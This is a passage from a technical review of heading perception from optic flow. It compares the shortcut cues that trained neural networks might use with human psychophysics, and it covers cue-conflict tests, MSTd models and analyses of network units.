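Another candidate cue is a comparison of flow speed on the two sides of the view. In *Use of target drift in heading judgments*, Li, Rushton and colleagues (2025) describe how this works in a corridor, where equal flow on both sides means that the walker is in the middle and faster flow on the right means that the right wall is nearer. They call it a crude version of the optic flow cue. The comparison can mislead a network because both depth and heading affect it. An observer heading to the right while approaching a frontal wall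 sees faster flow on the left, where the image points are further from the FOE. A walker who moves straight down a corridor, 1 m from the right wall and 3 m from the left, sees flow three times as fast on the right. A network that learned the comparison from frontal walls would estimate that this walker is heading left.

A network could also find the still point in the flow and report it as the heading without correcting for rotation. Its answer would then shift with the rate of turn and the depth of the scene.

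In some heading tasks, the motion of a single object can be enough. Li and colleagues tested whether twenty people could tell if they were heading to the left or right of a small yellow ball. The display simulated walking at 1 m/s toward 55 wireframe objects at distances of 4.4 to 8.4 m. In one condition the ball moved along with the objects, in another it appeared only after the motion had stopped, and in a third it moved on an otherwise empty screen. If the ball drifts rightward, the observer is heading to the left of it, so its drift is enough to answer the question. Over four experiments, people's precision with the ball's drift alone was 1.53° or better, at least as good as with the rest of the scene and no drift. Adding the rest of the scene to the drift did not improve precision.

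The third condition contained no flow pattern and no visible focus. A network that only has to classify heading as left or right of a visible target could likewise use the target alone. Experimenters usually prevent this by showing the target at the end or by asking for an angle relative to the camera. Drift alone does not give that angle, though Li and colleagues explain that the slightly different drift rates in the two eyes can supply the missing scale.

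### Cues that need no motion

A network can lower its error without using the input. If the training measure is squared error, the best constant answer is the average heading in the training set. In a collection of road videos where headings vary around straight ahead with a standard deviation of 2°, always answering "straight ahead" gives a root-mean-square error of 2°, which looks excellent. The same answer would be useless on Layton and Steinmetz's training set, which includes translation in every direction. Usually this cue only partly determines a network's answer. When a flow field fits several headings, the answer with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how often each occurred in training, so answers shift toward the common heading as the flow becomes less clear.

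Networks that receive images can also use the static layout of a scene. The edges of a straight road meet at a point in the image that marks the road's direction. Cars usually follow the road, so this point usually coincides with the FOE, and a network can find it in one still image. But a car moving forward at 25 m/s and sideways at 1 m/s during a lane change heads 2.3° away from this point. On flat ground, the horizon also gives the vertical part of the heading, since a vehicle moving parallel to the ground heads toward a point on the horizon.

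Li and colleagues list two further layout cues, which indicate heading mainly by how they change. The first is splay angle, the angle between the image of a road edge and the vertical. When the left splay angle grows and the right one shrinks, the traveller is drifting to the right. The second is the outline of a large upright surface, which changes shape with the direction of approach. A rectangle, for example, becomes a trapezoid if the heading shifts to one side. A single frame can also contain motion streaks like those that Niehorster and colleagues imitated with pairs of dots.

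### Two averages that give the right heading

A frontal wall shows how good a shortcut can be. Take a camera with a symmetric 90° view, so that with $f = 1$ both $x$ and $y$ run from −1 to 1. The rule needs two numbers. One is the mean horizontal flow. The other is the mean divergence $D$, where divergence is the rate at which the horizontal flow increases toward the right plus the rate at which the vertical flow increases upward. Without rotation the flow equation gives

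$$\overline{\dot{x}} = \frac{\bar{x}\,T_z - fT_x}{Z} = -\frac{fT_x}{Z}, \qquad D = \frac{2T_z}{Z}$$

because the average of $x$ over a symmetric view is zero. Dividing one by the other removes both the depth and the speed:

$$\tan(\text{heading}) = \frac{T_x}{T_z} = -\frac{2\,\overline{\dot{x}}}{f\,D}$$

For a heading of 10°, a depth of 4 m and a forward speed of 1 m/s, the mean horizontal flow is −0.0441 and the mean divergence is 0.5. The formula gives 0.176, which is the tangent of 10°. It is exact for any heading with a forward component and at any distance from the wall, even though it doesn't require locating the focus of expansion or comparing two depths.

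Now add the earlier example's yaw of 0.05 rad/s. It contributes $-R_y(f + x^2/f)$ to the horizontal flow at each point. The average of $x^2$ over the view is $f^2/3$, so the mean flow changes by $-\tfrac{4}{3}fR_y$, or −0.0667. The divergence due to yaw is $-3xR_y/f$, which cancels between the left and right halves. The rule therefore gives

$$\tan(\text{answer}) = \frac{T_x}{T_z} + \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{ZR_y}{T_z}$$

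which is 0.443, or 23.9°. With the wall at 8 m the answer is 35.4°, and at 16 m it is 51.2°. Pitch and roll leave the horizontal answer alone, because their contributions average out. An experimenter who tested the rule with a rolling camera would find nothing wrong with it.

A moving object makes the rule's estimate wrong even without rotation. If a uniform patch covers the right quarter of the view, from $x = 0.5$ to $x = 1$, and moves left at 0.3, the rest of the wall has a mean horizontal flow of −0.1066, and the area-weighted mean over the whole view is −0.1549. The patch has no internal divergence, so the mean divergence drops to 0.375 if we ignore its border. The formula then gives 0.826, or 39.6°, although the arrows on the visible part of the wall still radiate from 10°.

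Only part of this 30° error comes from the object's motion. If the patch were black and contributed no flow, the rule would already give 23.1°, because it would average over a view that no longer extends equally far to both sides. Flow also changes abruptly at the patch's border, and a network that included this jump in its estimate of divergence would output about 59°. A prediction for a moving object therefore has to specify how the supposed rule measures expansion.

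Training with rotation would push a network away from the plain rule, though not necessarily toward using parallax. On a frontal wall, only yaw makes the horizontal flow curve along $x$, giving it a second derivative of $-2R_y/f$. A network could estimate the yaw from this curvature, correct the mean flow, and obtain the right heading for any frontal wall at any rate of turn. But a slanted wall produces the same kind of curvature without rotation. If the wall is 4 m away along the camera's axis and turned by 11.3° so that its right side is nearer, the corrected rule gives a false yaw of −0.05 rad/s and a heading of 21°, while the uncorrected rule gives 6.4°. A rule that handles rotation may therefore still fail when the layout changes. The ground scenes in Layton and Steinmetz's training set would penalise the corrected rule, unless the network learned a different rule for each kind of scene.

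### Stimuli that separate the cues

An experimenter can test whether a network needs a cue by removing it, and whether the cue is enough to estimate heading by showing it alone. A cue conflict, a stimulus in which two cues indicate different headings, measures how much the network relies on each. Geirhos and colleagues recommend cue conflicts for studying object recognition, such as an image with the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin, and note that people can be tested on the same images.

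The result of a cue conflict is easiest to read as a slope. Niehorster and colleagues plotted how far people's answers moved from the motion FOE against how far the form FOE was from it. The slope is 0 if people use only motion and 1 if they use only form. They varied the true heading at random between 8° left and 8° right, and used conflicts in both directions and of two sizes. This variation matters for networks too, because with a single heading and a single conflict, an apparent pull toward the second cue could be a pull toward the centre. A slope of 0.5 could mean that the network averages the cues on every trial or that it follows each cue on half the trials, and the spread of the individual answers shows which.

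The table gives the error, in degrees, expected from each cue when the true heading is 10° to the right. Positive errors are too far right. The forward speed is 1 m/s, the wall is 4 m away and there is no rotation unless stated. The left–right comparison averages the outward flow in each half of the view, then divides the difference between the two averages by twice their sum. On a plain wall, this gives the exact tangent of the heading. The most common heading is straight ahead. In the last column, the wall carries a photograph of a road whose edges meet straight ahead. A dash means the display lacks the cue.

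| Stimulus | Global averages | Left–right comparison | Still point, uncorrected | Most common heading | Road edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain case | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Yaw of 0.05 rad/s | +14 | +14 | +12 | −10 | −10 |
| Same yaw, wall at 8 m | +25 | +25 | +32 | −10 | −10 |
| Same yaw, dots at 4 m and 8 m mixed evenly | +18 | +18 | +12 or +32 | −10 | – |
| Left half of the view at 4 m, right half at 8 m | +9 | +7 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
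| Right quarter covered by a patch moving left | +30 | +70 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Right quarter covered by a black patch | +13 | +12 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| All flow arrows given the same length | 0 | −3 | 0 | −10 | – |
| One still frame | – | – | – | −10 | −10 |
| Photograph changed so that the road edges meet 20° to the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +10 |

A network that recovered heading from the geometry of the flow would have no error in any row with motion, provided the display contained enough information. Under yaw, the single walls are a poor test of this because they contain no parallax. The mixed dots are a fairer test, because parallax gives the correct heading of exactly 10°, while every shortcut in the table gives a wrong one. A network that used parallax should also improve with denser texture, as Li and Warren's observers did, because its pairs of near and far points would lie closer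 together. One that used the averages would have an error of 18° at any density.

Varying the depth exposes the averages only if depth differs from one side of the image to the other. In a cloud of dots where near and far points are spread evenly, the position term in the mean flow still cancels, and the rule gives about 10° if there is no rotation. With the left half of the wall at 4 m and the right half at 8 m, it gives 18.9°, and with the two halves exchanged, 0.6°. Most clouds in the experiments on people are evenly spread, so their depth variation would not expose the averages.

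Scrambling speeds also fails to show whether a network uses the FOE or the global averages. If every arrow keeps its direction but receives a random length, the FOE stays in place, and the averages give the same heading apart from noise, because longer and shorter arrows are equally likely on both sides. Giving all the arrows the same length changes the heading estimate based on the left–right comparison by only 3°. To make the averages give the wrong heading, an experimenter would have to lengthen the arrows on one side, which in effect brings that side nearer. Scrambling the directions while keeping the lengths destroys both the focus and the averages, so any remaining success must come from the pattern of speeds or from cues other than motion.

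Sparse displays can expose a network that relies on the averages, provided the flow is otherwise perfect. Two exact arrows that aren't in line are enough to locate the FOE, but the averages need many arrows because a few dots are rarely spread evenly around the centre of the view. If the network has the exact expansion and the dots fall at random on the wall, heading estimates from the averages have a standard deviation of about 14° with 5 dots and still about 2° with 200.

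For moving objects, position and visibility should vary separately. The moving patch in the table leaves the FOE uncovered, so it causes errors in estimates based on the averages but not in those based on the still point. People showed the opposite pattern with Warren and Saunders's object, which biased them only when it covered the heading point. The black patch is also a control for the averages, since it should cause an error of 13° by itself. In a conference abstract, *Effects of visual cues on flow parsing and simultaneous heading perception*, Shan, Yang and Li (2024) describe the hypothesis that people include an object's motion in their heading estimate when they cannot identify it as the object's own. This cannot be the whole explanation for people, because Warren and Saunders's observers saw the object nearly every time and still made errors, but it is a reason to test networks with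 both obvious and camouflaged objects. The object must not fill most of the view, or it becomes unclear which part of the image is the stationary scene, and Geirhos and colleagues ask that any test under changed conditions have a well-defined correct answer.

Random-dot displays remove roads, horizons and other layout. But Lyon and Layton (2025) point out in another conference abstract, *The influence of realistic optic flow and ecological self-motion statistics*, that the flow in minimal dot displays differs substantially from the rich flow of real surroundings. A network trained on street videos might fail on dots because the road edges are missing, or because it cannot measure the motion of small dots. Its results on dot displays with conflicting cues are therefore informative only if it estimates heading correctly from plain dot displays.

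Removing the motion is a more direct test of whether a network relies on scene layout. An experimenter can show the network one frame repeatedly, or the frames of a video in random order. If its answers still follow the true heading from scene to scene, they must come from the appearance of the frames, including any blur. If it gives the same answer for every scene, this suggests that it is defaulting to the most common heading, which a blank input can help check. Playing the video backwards reverses the true direction of travel without changing the frames, but a network that has only seen forward travel has had no chance to learn the right response.

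Networks that take several frames can also combine information over time, and adding different kinds of noise shows how they do it. In *Integration Mechanisms for Heading Perception*, Sikoglu, Calabro and colleagues (2010) showed five people 12 frames of simulated motion through a cloud of dots. In one condition, each dot received a new random deviation at every step, so averaging over either dots or time would reduce the noise. In another, each dot kept the same deviation throughout, so averaging over time would not help. In the third, all the dots moved consistently with a single heading, but that heading jumped at every step, so only averaging over time would help. People tolerated more noise when each dot's deviation changed at every step than when it stayed fixed. Their thresholds were about 8° at a noise level of 107° with changing deviations, but reached 8.5° at 69° with fixed ones.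 Sikoglu and colleagues conclude that people pool information over time as well as space, but less effectively over time.

The jumping heading can test whether a network averages over time. If the jumps have a standard deviation of 9°, the estimates of a network that uses only the last step will scatter by 9°, and those of a network that averages all 11 steps will scatter by 2.7°.

### What held-out data can miss

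Researchers usually check a trained network by measuring its error on data held back from training. Layton and Steinmetz shuffled their simulated flow fields and divided them into training, validation and test sets, so all the sets contain the same two kinds of scene, five wall distances and three forward speeds. Any regularity the simulation creates in the training fields also appears in the test fields, and a rule based on it works equally well on both. The low test error shows that the network has not merely memorised its examples.

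They also tested their networks on fields from other simulations. One set has 10,000 fields of pure translation toward a frontal wall 1 to 8 m away, with headings up to 45° from straight ahead. It includes a wall distance and some speeds that never occurred in training, so it is a sensible test of whether a network can handle them. However, no score on this set could be evidence that a network locates the FOE, because the two averages, applied horizontally and vertically, give the exact heading for all 10,000 fields. Geirhos and colleagues advise running a simple baseline like this before crediting a network with an ability.

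### One error, several causes

In the table, a yaw in front of the 4 m wall causes errors of 14°, 14° and 12° for the three motion cues, which are too close for any ordinary measurement of a network's bias to separate. But the cues respond differently to distance. At 16 m, the averages give an error of 41° and the midline no longer has a still point. The moving patch separates the three cues more clearly, with errors of 30°, 70° and 0°. The most common heading and the road edges also predict the same error in most rows, but turning the road in the photograph to the right separates them.

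A network with a centre bias, meaning that its answers lean toward the middle of the view, may have learned that most training headings lie there. But Warren and Saunders got the same bias from a model that had learned no such preference. Each of its detectors compares the directions of the flow arrows with the pattern for one heading and gives more weight to arrows near that heading. Near the edge of the screen, part of a detector's region is empty, so a neighbouring detector closer to the middle responds more strongly. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could train a network on headings that are mostly 20° to the right. A learned preference would pull answers toward 20°, while the edge effect would still pull them toward the middle.

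The same model also reproduces people's errors with moving objects. When the object was in front of the heading point, its heading estimate shifted by about 1.5° if the wall was visible through the object and by 3° if it was not. These shifts are close to the human biases measured with mixed object placements. The model does not use speed and cannot handle rotation, so a network could match these human errors with an equally limited computation.

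An error that people don't make doesn't prove that a network uses a shortcut either. The parallax algorithm that Foulkes and colleagues tested works directly from the geometry, by subtracting the flow of neighbouring points, yet it made large errors under noise. People's thresholds only about doubled under the strongest noise, from roughly 0.5° to 1°, when there were 50 dots or more.

Of the models compared, a heuristic by Wang and Cutting best matched how human thresholds varied across the displays. It rules out headings that lie between two image points moving toward each other, and it combines this evidence from many pairs. It explained 81% of the variation in people's thresholds, against 51% for the subtraction of neighbouring points, 32% for Perrone's templates and 27% for the search for the best-fitting translation. Its thresholds were much higher than people's, though, so it matched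 the pattern of human performance but not the level. To identify a cue from errors, an experimenter therefore needs to predict the errors that cue would produce, taking into account its sensitivity to noise, and to include at least one display for which rival cues would produce different errors.

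## Do networks trained on flow fields make the same errors as people?

A network that receives only a flow field cannot use road edges or the horizon, so any shortcut it uses must depend on the flow vectors or on how often each heading occurred in training. The most direct comparisons of such networks with people come from Oliver Layton's laboratory at Colby College, and two of its results seem to conflict.

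Maus (2021) trained convolutional networks on optic flow arranged as image data for an honours thesis supervised by Layton, *Estimating Heading from Optic Flow with Neural Networks*. Maus claims "human-like accuracy" for a simple network. Layton and Steinmetz summarise the journal paper that followed, Maus and Layton (2022), *Estimating heading from optic flow*, as showing that convolutional networks trained for accuracy did not match people when an object moved independently, the flow was sparse or the observer rotated.

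### How both results can hold

The two claims probably describe different conditions. Maus also trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one flow field to the next, and found that it outperformed the simple network on several types of flow inconsistent with the observer's motion. The simple network must therefore have made errors on that flow, so its human-like accuracy most plausibly refers to easier displays. Curtis (2022), in *A Colby Grad Gets Noticed for Her Research in Machine Learning*, an article from the college's news service, reports that the networks came somewhat close to people, who still did better in dark surroundings. Darkness leaves few visible points to follow, so Curtis is probably describing the result for sparse flow.

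Whether a network's errors count as human-like also depends on which human result they are compared with. People are accurate to about 1° near straight ahead, but Layton and Steinmetz cite errors of about 15° when headings cover the full horizontal circle, and of 10° to 15° when translation and rotation are combined, even for headings within 6° of straight ahead. A network with an average error of 5° would look poor against the first figure and good against the others. The choice of comparison is particularly important for the rotation result. A network that does worse than people has failed badly if those people are off by 15°, but may have failed only slightly if they are looking at dense texture, where they err by less than 4°.

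A person and a network could be equally accurate and still make different errors. If the person's answers were all 3° too close to the centre, and the network's were all 3° off but scattered to either side, their average absolute error would be the same, but they would be unlikely to be using the same rule.

### What the size of an error leaves open

Layton and Steinmetz's summary gives the conditions in which the networks fell short, but not the direction of their errors. Later tests from the same laboratory show why the direction matters. In *ReLU, Sparseness, and the Encoding of Optic Flow in Neural Networks* (2024), Layton, Peng and Steinmetz trained eight networks on the walls and ground planes described earlier, with rotation included. Four were convolutional and four were multilayer perceptrons, which lack the convolutional stage. The networks in each group differed in their activation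 function, the formula that turns a unit's summed input into its output. ReLU outputs zero for negative input and leaves positive input unchanged, leaky ReLU lets a little negative input through, and GELU and Mish are smooth curves of roughly the same shape.

All eight networks estimated translation to within an average of 5.5° on new fields from the familiar scenes. The experimenters then disturbed the test fields to see which activation functions were most robust. The predictions below come from the flow equation rather than their paper, because they did not set out to identify the cue the networks used. The global averages are again the mean horizontal flow and the mean divergence, whose ratio gives the exact heading in front of a plain wall.

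Layton, Peng and Steinmetz made the flow sparse by setting a random share of the 225 arrows to zero length, so the network cannot distinguish a missing arrow from a point that is not moving. With 30% of the arrows missing, a network that searched for the still point would find about 67 false ones. Estimates from the global averages would be affected much less, because the zeros shrink the mean flow and the mean divergence by the same factor on average. For a wall and a heading of 10°, these estimates would scatter by about 1.5° with 30% of the arrows missing and 7° with 90% missing.

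All eight networks performed poorly when at least 90% of the arrows were removed. At intermediate levels of removal, the networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU had about 40% less error than the others. A network that relied on the still point should have failed long before 90%, so the results fit better with some form of pooling over the field. They don't show that the networks used averages, because matching the whole field to a template also works with many arrows missing.

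For the noise test, the experimenters moved a share of the arrows to random positions in the grid. This leaves the mean flow unchanged but reduces the mean divergence, because a displaced arrow no longer fits the expansion around it. An estimate based on these averages would therefore exaggerate sideways headings, turning a heading of 10° into 14° with 30% of the arrows displaced and 19° with 50%. A network that relied more on the average training heading as the flow became less clear would instead err toward that average. The published measure, mean absolute error, does not distinguish between these opposite errors.

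This noise also differs from that in Foulkes and colleagues' experiment on people, which left each dot in place and perturbed its direction of motion. Perturbing directions reduces the mean flow and the mean divergence by the same proportion, about 3% at the strongest level they used, so a heading estimated from these means would still be correct on average. A network could therefore tolerate one kind of noise as well as people do and fail on the other.

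### Which way a moving object pushes the answer

The moving object in these tests was a square patch of identical arrows that pointed in a random direction and had the mean speed of the original field. An object moving sideways at a constant distance from the observer produces roughly this pattern. The patch ranged from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 grid positions, and every network's error grew with the size of the patch.

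The averages predict that the error grows with the size of the patch. If we ignore which part of the wall the patch hides, a 3 × 3 patch moving left in front of a wall 4 m away would add an error of about 2° at a heading of 10°, and a 6 × 6 patch would add about 8°. But nearly any rule becomes less accurate as more of the flow becomes misleading. At 12 × 12, the patch fills 64% of the view, and it is no longer obvious which motion belongs to the scene.

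The direction of the error is more informative. Take an object that moves right at speed $s$ in front of a wall. A rule based on the averages registers extra rightward flow, which is what a more leftward heading would produce, so its answer shifts left. Subtracting the object's flow from the wall's flow at the object's border has the opposite effect. If the wall expands at rate $k$ around a heading on the horizontal midline, the difference is

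$$\Delta\dot{x} = k\left[x - \left(x_F + \frac{s}{k}\right)\right], \qquad \Delta\dot{y} = ky$$

These vectors radiate from a point to the right of the true heading. A method that combines them with differences from the rest of the scene will err to the right, in the direction the object moves.

*Competitive Dynamics in MSTd* (Layton and Fajen, 2016) collects the human errors for three kinds of object. The table shows the errors for an object crossing the observer's path from left to right, next to the directions that the flow equation predicts for the two rules.

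| Object | People | Global averages | Subtraction at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches the observer | about 3° left | left | left |
| Keeps its distance | about 1° right | left | right |
| Moves away | less than 3° right | left | right |

An object that stays at a constant distance can distinguish the two rules, and Layton, Peng and Steinmetz used a patch of this kind in their tests. An approaching object cannot, because both rules then predict errors in the same direction as people's. The mean signed error relative to the patch's direction would show whether the networks err in that direction, as people do, or in the opposite one. Sorting the trials by the patch's position would also help, because Warren and Saunders found that people erred only when the object covered the heading point, while the averages are sensitive to an object anywhere in the view.

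Maus and Layton's result for moving objects, as summarised, is therefore consistent with reliance on the averages but doesn't establish it. The result is also consistent with a network that uses the still point. Such a network would be unaffected by an object elsewhere but could fail completely when the object covered that point, and averaging its errors over many object positions would hide the difference.

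### What the rotation failure suggests

A network that used either the averages or the still point would misjudge heading in the direction of the turn, as people do. Changing the depth of the scene distinguishes such a network from one that removes the flow caused by rotation.

Layton, Peng and Steinmetz's strongest test of this used a cloud of dots at varying depths, a type of scene that was not in their networks' training data. The translations and rotations had the same distribution as in training. The cloud should not be intrinsically hard, because it contains depth differences and the simulated arrows have no measurement noise. The field has 225 arrows, far more than a classical search for the best-fitting translation needs.

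All eight networks still made considerably larger errors in the cloud than in the familiar scenes. Their low error on walls and ground must therefore come from learning something that depends on how depth varies across those surfaces, rather than a general solution to the flow equation. They may have estimated yaw from the curvature of a wall's flow, for example, but the result doesn't show which regularity they used.

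The size of the failure also depended on the activation function. The perceptrons with ReLU or leaky ReLU had about half the translation error of those with GELU or Mish, and about a quarter of the rotation error. Their errors on the familiar scenes had been nearly the same, so the networks had learned rules that worked differently outside the training scenes. The noise test also suggests this. At intermediate noise levels, the perceptrons with ReLU or leaky ReLU had about 7.5° less error than convolutional networks with the same activation functions. This may be because a convolutional layer combines neighbouring arrows, and shuffling makes neighbours unrelated.

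Maus and Layton's finding on rotation does not by itself show that their networks used the still point or the averages, because a network that corrected for rotation in its training scenes could still estimate heading less accurately than people in a new scene.

### Why earlier flow helps

Layton and Steinmetz report that Maus and Layton's networks agreed better with human judgements when recurrent connections let them process flow over time. Layton and Fajen describe an experiment on people that suggests one reason. An object approached from the side and crossed the observer's path at the end of the trial. The display lasted between 150 and 1500 ms, and its last 150 ms were always the same. People made errors of about 6° when they saw only that last part, but much smaller errors when they had also seen the approach. A network that takes one flow field at a time estimates the same heading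 from the final field in both cases, so it cannot reproduce this result.

Layton and Fajen explain the human result with competition between units in a model of MSTd, an area of the primate brain whose neurons respond to large patterns of optic flow. Each unit has a template of the expansion produced by one heading, and it responds more strongly the better the incoming flow matches that template. Active units also excite themselves and inhibit the others. Before the object reaches the path, the unit for the true heading matches best and suppresses the others. When the object covers the heading point, the flow begins to match another unit's template better, but that unit is already suppressed, so the estimate moves only a little during a brief disturbance.

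They compared this model with two that treat each moment separately: Warren and Saunders's template model and a model by Royden that matches templates to differences between nearby flow vectors. Both produced erratic estimates as the object moved, and smoothing the flow signals over time did not make them behave like people. A passively fading trace is not enough because activity in MSTd decays with a time constant of 81 ms, so only about 16% of the trace would remain after 150 ms of new input. To keep an earlier heading for longer, the units have to maintain it by exciting themselves and suppressing the alternatives.

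Because of this stability, the model updates its estimate too slowly when the heading changes. Ali, Decker and Layton found a similar lag in people when they switched the heading partway through a trial.

A trained recurrent network need not work this way. Maus credits the improvement to the temporal dimension in general, and time can help for a different reason in each difficult condition. With a moving object, the network can keep the heading it estimated before the object arrived. With sparse flow, it can average over successive sets of points. With rotation, it can use the acceleration of the flow, the cue that Burlingham and Heeger proposed for people. If the heading never changes within a training sequence, the network might also learn the shortcut of treating the heading as constant, which can lower its error.

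Each possibility predicts a different result. Holding one flow field constant would remove the acceleration but still let the network average out noise. Changing the heading halfway through would show whether the network relies on a fixed heading. Varying how much of an object's approach the network is shown, as in the human experiment, would measure its memory directly.

### Leaving out flow that does not fit

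People's errors also depend on how fast an object moves. In an experiment by Dokka and colleagues, the heading error rose with the object's speed, peaked at intermediate speeds, then fell to nearly zero. The global averages do not predict this fall. For the patch in the previous section, which covered the right quarter of the view, and a true heading of 10° right, the averages would give 40° at a patch speed of 0.3, 60° at a speed of 1 and 72° at a speed of 2.

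*Flow parsing as causal source separation* (Scherff and Lappe, 2025) reproduces the rise and fall with a model that needs neither training nor memory. The model applies Jepson and Heeger's search separately to different parts of the view and maps how well every possible heading fits the flow in each part. The map usually has one peak if the scene is rigid, but if the part contains a moving object, no single heading explains all the arrows, and the map often has two peaks with a saddle between them at the object's position. The shape of each map determines whether the model uses it to estimate heading or the object's motion.

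This sorting explains the effect of speed. A slow object barely changes the flow, so the model includes its region but the heading estimate shifts little. A very fast object produces such an obvious mismatch that the model leaves its region out. At intermediate speeds, the object's motion is large enough to shift the estimate but still consistent enough with self-motion that the model includes its region. The model also reproduces how the direction of the error changes depending on whether the object keeps its distance.

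Scherff and Lappe note that motion toward a single plane can also produce two peaks, because two different self-motions can fit the same flow. Two peaks therefore do not always indicate an object, and the sorting is least reliable in front of a bare wall, which is the scene used for half of the laboratory's training fields.

Scherff and Lappe's model and Layton and Fajen's explain different parts of the human data. The first sorts a single flow field, so it cannot use earlier views of the object and does not explain the effect of viewing time. However, Scherff and Lappe point out that eye movements often interrupt natural flow after about 300 ms, and they question whether processes that take time to develop could work that quickly. People may both exclude flow that clearly does not fit and keep an earlier estimate when the flow is ambiguous. Varying the object's speed and the viewing time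 in the same test would show whether a trained network does either.

### Few arrows and noisy arrows

Sparse flow alone need not cause large errors in people. In Foulkes and colleagues' experiments, thresholds fell steeply as the number of dots increased, then levelled off somewhere between 15 and 35 dots. The main experiment had nineteen observers. A second group of twenty, including three from the first, saw the range from 5 to 50 dots in finer steps.

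Each display lasted 2 seconds and each dot only 250 ms, so these people saw about 40 dots in all when 5 were on the screen at a time. A network that receives one flow field gets only 5 arrows. By the previous section's estimate, averages from 5 random dots scatter by 14°, but pooling eight independent sets would reduce this to about 5°. Part of people's advantage on sparse flow could therefore come from longer exposure. A fair comparison would give the network the whole sequence or show people a single brief field.

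The effect of noise on people is harder to explain by averaging. With 50 dots, the strongest noise roughly doubled their thresholds, but Foulkes and colleagues found little or no effect of noise with 5 dots. If people averaged independent errors across dots, noise should contribute about three times as much with 5 dots as with 50. Thresholds with 5 dots were already high and more variable, which makes an increase harder to detect. Still, a network that pools arrows by plain averaging should show a clear increase, so adding noise to very sparse flow is a useful test.

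Foulkes and colleagues tested four models, including Wang and Cutting's heuristic, which rules out headings between two converging points. It can do so because points on opposite sides of the heading always move apart during forward motion through a stationary scene. Five dots form only 10 pairs, few of which converge, while 50 dots form 1,225. As pairs are added, the early ones rule out many headings, and later ones mostly exclude headings already ruled out. With so many pairs, a few false convergences caused by noise have little influence.

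Pooling protects Perrone's templates in a similar way, but it does not protect the version of neighbouring-vector subtraction that Foulkes and colleagues tested. The search for the best-fitting translation uses the whole field, but it assumes that one combination of translation and rotation explains the flow vectors, and noise makes wrong combinations fit nearly as well as the right one. Foulkes and colleagues ruled out two of the four models because they performed very differently from people. The other two reproduced some features of the human results, but neither reproduced all of them.

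### Templates learned without labels

Designers choose the templates in these models, and Layton points out that these templates build in assumptions about the scene. A radial template, for example, suits motion toward a frontal wall. *ARTFLOW* (Layton, 2021) presents a network that learns its templates from flow without being given the heading.

The network first converts ten frames of flow into the responses of 5,000 units tuned to local direction and speed. An 8 × 8 grid of modules learns patterns in separate parts of the view, and a final module learns combinations of those patterns. Each module compares its input with the templates it has already stored. It represents the input as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ containing each response $m$ and its complement $1-m$, and measures the match with a template $\mathbf{w}$ as

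$$\Gamma = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, w_i)}{\sum_i x_i}$$

The module adjusts that template slightly if the match reaches a threshold, and stores a new one if no template matches well enough. Suppose a module has two inputs, with responses 0.8 and 0.2, and a template stored from responses of 0.6 and 0.3. The vectors are (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7), so the match is 1.7/2, or 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8 the module adjusts the existing template, and with a threshold of 0.9 it stores a new one.

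The templates form without heading labels, so they cannot form around a shortcut that predicts the right answer. But the network still needs labels to report a heading. Layton trained two decoders, one linear and one nonlinear, to convert the final module's activity into heading angles. A decoder can use any pattern in that activity that correlates with heading in the training set.

The templates also depend on the training scenes. Modules at the bottom of the view learn the flow of the ground, while those at the top learn the flow of trees or ceilings. This could make heading estimates more accurate in similar places and less accurate where the layout differs. Layton therefore trained ARTFLOW on simulated flights through a neighbourhood and also tested it in a warehouse. ARTFLOW estimated self-motion far more accurately than a network of the same structure that used a simpler rule, Hebbian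 learning, but this does not show whether it makes the same errors as people.

More recent work has varied the training scenes but has not repeated Maus and Layton's comparison with human judgements. Lyon and Layton trained deep networks on flow from either minimal dot displays or realistic virtual environments, then compared the tuning of the networks' units with that of MSTd neurons.

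## What do the units inside heading networks encode?

A network's output is only a few numbers, which is one reason the errors in the previous section fit several rules at once. The activity of its units provides more detail. Experimenters can measure which self-motion each unit responds to, test whether heading can be read from many units together, and compare the units with neurons in monkeys. The comparisons with neurons have led to conflicting conclusions. In one line of work, networks trained to estimate self-motion come to resemble the brain's motion areas, but in another, the accurate networks resemble MSTd less than a model that estimates self-motion badly does.

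### Tuning curves and the heading tuning index

A tuning curve describes how a unit's response changes with one property of the stimulus. To measure tuning for self-motion, Layton and Steinmetz gave their trained networks 514 flow fields of pure translation, in directions that covered the whole sphere in steps of 11.25°, and another 514 of pure rotation. They recorded the response of every unit in the last layer before the output. To find a unit's preferred heading, they multiplied each tested direction by the unit's response to it and added the results as vectors.

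The length of that sum shows how selective the unit is. The heading tuning index (HTI) divides it by the length the sum would have if all the vectors pointed the same way:

$$\text{HTI} = \frac{\left|\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{e}_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|r_i\,\mathbf{e}_i\right|}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response to heading $i$, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in that direction. Suppose a unit responds with 5 to rightward motion, 2 to forward, 1 to leftward and 2 to backward. Forward and backward cancel, right minus left leaves 4, and the responses total 10, so the HTI is 0.4. A unit that responds to a single heading has an HTI of 1, and one that responds equally to all headings has an HTI of 0. But a unit that responds with 5 to both forward and backward motion and 0 to sideways motion also has an HTI of 0, even though its response depends on heading.

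The choice of test directions also affects the HTI and the measured preferred heading. Equal steps in azimuth and elevation crowd the directions near straight up and straight down. With evenly spread directions, a broadly tuned unit whose response is 1 plus the cosine of the angle between the heading and its best direction would have an HTI of 1/3, whatever that best direction is. On the equal-step grid, its HTI is about 1/2 if the best direction is up and 1/4 if it is to the side. If the best direction is 45° above the horizontal, the unit appears to prefer about 63°.

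A unit distinguishes similar headings best where its tuning curve is steepest, not where it peaks. If its response follows a cosine that peaks for rightward motion, the response changes fastest around straight ahead. MSTd can therefore be most sensitive to small changes in heading near straight ahead, even though many of its neurons prefer sideways motion and few prefer forward motion.

### Reading heading out with a probe

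Tuning curves describe units one at a time. A linear probe tests what a decoder can read from many of them together, by fitting a weighted sum of their activity to the true heading:

$$\hat{\theta} = b + \sum_j w_j h_j$$

A probe estimates heading from the activity $h_j$ of each unit $j$ in a layer, using weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$. The experimenter fits only $w_j$ and $b$, leaving the network unchanged, and tests the probe on new flow fields. A low error means that heading can be read from the layer, but the network's own output has different weights and may not use the information the probe uses.

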